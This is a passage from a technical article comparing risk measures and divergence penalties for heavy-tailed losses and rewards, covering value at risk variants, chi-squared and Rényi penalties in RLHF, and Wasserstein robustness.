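which is 8.9 at $\alpha=5\%$ and 20 at $\alpha=1\%$. The designer still has to choose $\alpha$, but the value responds to that choice much less violently than the exponential value responds to a clip.

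An agent that uses conditional value at risk does not become more cautious as the stakes grow. Suppose a position loses 1 with probability 0.1% and otherwise gains 1. The average over its worst 5% of outcomes is a gain of 0.96, so the agent accepts it, and would still accept it with the stakes multiplied by a billion. An agent with exponential utility refuses once the stake exceeds $\ln(999)/a$, or about 6.9 at $a=1$. Herdegen and colleagues point out that this matters for bank regulation, which adopted conditional value at risk (under the name expected shortfall) for market risk. A bank can offset a higher chance of default with larger profits in good times, but its creditors don't receive those profits. The paper also shows that the measure does reject large enough versions of any position that can lose money and has no positive expected gain.

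Conditional value at risk is also harder to optimise over multiple time steps. The standard exact method expands the state to include a record of the cost so far. In Smith and Chapman's stormwater system, this made the computation 491 times as large, which explains most of the extra running time compared with exponential utility.

A designer can avoid the record by applying the risk measure separately at each step. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, develop this approach for a broad class of risk measures and for costs that are unbounded above but have a finite moment of some order. They prove that, under suitable conditions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. But the step-by-step value can be far more pessimistic than the measure applied to the total cost. Suppose a cost of 100 occurs only if two successive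 events, each with probability 5%, both happen. At $\alpha=5\%$, the conditional value at risk of the total is 5. The step-by-step value is 100, the same as if the cost were certain.

### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk keeps the exponential but lets each option choose its own risk parameter:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf_{a>0}\left\{\frac1a\ln E[\exp(aL)] + \frac1a\ln\frac1\alpha\right\}.$$

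Entropic value at risk equals the worst mean loss over all distributions within a KL divergence of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ nats from the original. Mishura and colleagues note that the exponential expectation only has to be finite up to some positive $a$, so the designer doesn't need to know where $a^*$ is, provided it isn't zero. In the one-state task at $\alpha=5\%$, the minimum over $a$ is about 11.0, at $a=0.435$, below the critical 0.527. Su and colleagues show that for such tasks an optimal policy can use the same rule at every step, whereas conditional value at risk generally requires a policy that depends on the history.

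For the Pareto loss, every term in the infimum is infinite, so entropic value at risk is infinite too. Switching to it therefore doesn't keep the objective finite when losses are heavy-tailed.

Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, fill the gap between the two measures. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family indexed by an order $q$:

$$D_q(Q,P) = \frac{1}{q-1}\ln E_P\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)^q\right].$$

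As $q$ tends to 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and a higher order never gives a smaller divergence. With $p=q/(q-1)$, the worst mean loss within $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is at most

$$\alpha^{-1/p}\,E[|L|^p]^{1/p},$$

so a finite moment of order $p$ is enough. Setting $p=1$ gives conditional value at risk, and letting $p$ go to infinity gives entropic value at risk.

| Measure at $\alpha=5\%$ | Value for the Pareto loss |
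|---|---|
| Conditional value at risk ($p=1$) | 8.9 |
| Rényi version, $p=1.5$ | 12.0 |
| Rényi version, $p=1.9$ | 22.7 |
| Rényi version, $p\geq2$ | infinite |
| Entropic value at risk | infinite |

All of these measures double when the loss doubles, so none of them restores exponential utility's growing aversion to large stakes.

### Penalties other than KL

In fine-tuning, the usual KL penalty fails for heavy-tailed rewards because it charges too little for making very rare responses less rare. The chi-squared divergence charges much more:

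$$\chi^2(\pi,\pi_0) = E_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^2\right]-1.$$

The earlier policy that gained 20 in mean reward for a KL divergence of 0.0105 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

With a penalty of $\beta\chi^2$, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by an amount that rises linearly with the reward, instead of exponentially. If $\beta$ is large enough that no multiplier would be negative, the value of the objective is

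$$E_{\pi_0}[U] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(U)}{4\beta}.$$

The objective is therefore finite when the reward's variance under the base model is finite. A reward with tail $1/x^3$ meets this condition, and its objective at $\beta=1$ is 1.69, compared with a base mean of 1.5. A reward with tail $1/x^2$ narrowly fails this condition. Clipping that reward at a million works much better with the stronger chi-squared penalty, which gives an objective of 8.2 at $\beta=1$, than with the KL penalty, which gives about 999,972.

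A fixed Rényi penalty leaves the objective infinite for any heavy tail. A policy that returns only responses with rewards above $t$, and keeps their relative odds, has a Rényi divergence of $\ln(1/P(U>t))$ at every order, the same as its KL divergence. (Pichler and Schlotter use a distribution of this kind to show that the divergence need not depend on the order.) For the Pareto reward, the penalised objective is then at least $t-2\beta\ln t$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases.

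A fixed Rényi budget does limit the reward. By Pichler and Schlotter's bound, a policy whose order-3 Rényi divergence from the base model is at most 0.0105 nats can have a mean Pareto reward of at most 2.54, whereas a KL budget of the same size sets no limit. Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for a fixed Rényi budget. It covers tails that fall like $\exp(-x^\theta)$ for some positive $\theta$, which includes many heavy tails but not power laws. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, described earlier, higher-order Rényi regularisation reduced the growth of extreme rewards and kept the training reward closer to the stronger reward model's scores than KL did.

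*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which a mixed chi-squared penalty reduced over-optimisation and made training more robust than the usual KL penalty did. This supports using the stronger penalty in practice, but it is little evidence about infinite values, because over-optimisation also occurs when the objective is finite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations still use KL as of 2026, and that many alternatives have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

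Penalties on rare responses call for caution because they also apply to good ones. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to 50% gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 250,000. Chi-squared divergence can also grow much faster with response length, because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies over independent tokens while KL divergence adds. If each of 1,000 independent tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the whole response has a KL divergence of roughly 5 and a chi-squared divergence of about 21,000.

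### Robustness to nearby distributions

Another approach is to minimise the worst effective cost over all distributions near the observed data. Sadana and colleagues show that the usual definitions of "near" make the problem worse. A standard KL neighbourhood contains only distributions over losses already in the data, so it excludes any catastrophe that hasn't been observed. If the neighbourhood allows new losses of any size, the worst case is infinite.

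The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a finite type $p$, it is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance moved. Sadana and colleagues prove that the worst-case effective cost is unbounded for every finite $p$. For example, in a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 and type 2, an opponent can move one part in 10,000 of the probability a distance of 10, or one part in a million a distance of 100. At $a=1$, starting from a loss of zero, the first move adds about 2.2 to the exponential expectation and the second about $3\times10^{37}$. The expectation grows without limit as the opponent moves smaller fractions further.

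The exception is the type-infinity distance, which limits how far any probability mass can move. Each observed scenario can then shift by at most the radius $\varepsilon$, so the worst case is finite. If the loss is linear in the uncertain quantities, with the decision $z$ as the coefficients, the robust objective is the sample estimate plus $\varepsilon$ times a norm of $z$.

This protects against errors in the scenarios the agent has seen, but not against an unseen tail. For the Pareto loss with 10,000 samples and $a=1$, a radius of 1 raises the typical estimate from 90.8 to 91.8, while the true value is infinite. Sadana and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true optimum, but they assume an exponentially bounded tail. In their insurance example, choosing the radius by ordinary cross-validation could leave the insurer with a much higher risk on new data. Correcting the bias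 in the validation estimates reduced that risk, partly by raising the premiums.

### The remedies compared

The table applies each remedy to the Pareto loss, or to a reward with the same distribution for the two divergence rows.

| Remedy | Condition for a finite value | Pareto example, tail $1/x^2$ | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the total loss at $c$ | None | About $c-2\ln c$ at $a=1$ | The clip largely sets the value, and all losses beyond it count the same |
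| Keep $a$ below $a^*$ | Exponential-rate or lighter tail under every reachable policy | Impossible | Less risk aversion, and a limit that data can't confirm |
| Mean and variance | Finite variance | Infinite | Can reject an option that is better in every outcome |
| Conditional value at risk | Finite mean | 8.9 at $\alpha=5\%$ | No growing aversion to large stakes, and policies that depend on past costs |
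| Rényi version of order $p$ | Finite $p$-th moment | 12.0 at $p=1.5$, $\alpha=5\%$ | No growing aversion to large stakes |
| Entropic value at risk | $a^*$ above zero | Infinite | No growing aversion to large stakes, and no help with heavy tails |
| Chi-squared penalty | Finite variance under the base model | Infinite | Suppresses rare good responses too |
| Rényi budget of order $q$ | Finite moment of order $q/(q-1)$ | Finite for $q>2$ | Needs a strict budget, since a fixed penalty fails for heavy tails |
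| Type-infinity Wasserstein neighbourhood | None for a finite sample | Sample estimate plus $\varepsilon$ | No protection against an unseen tail |
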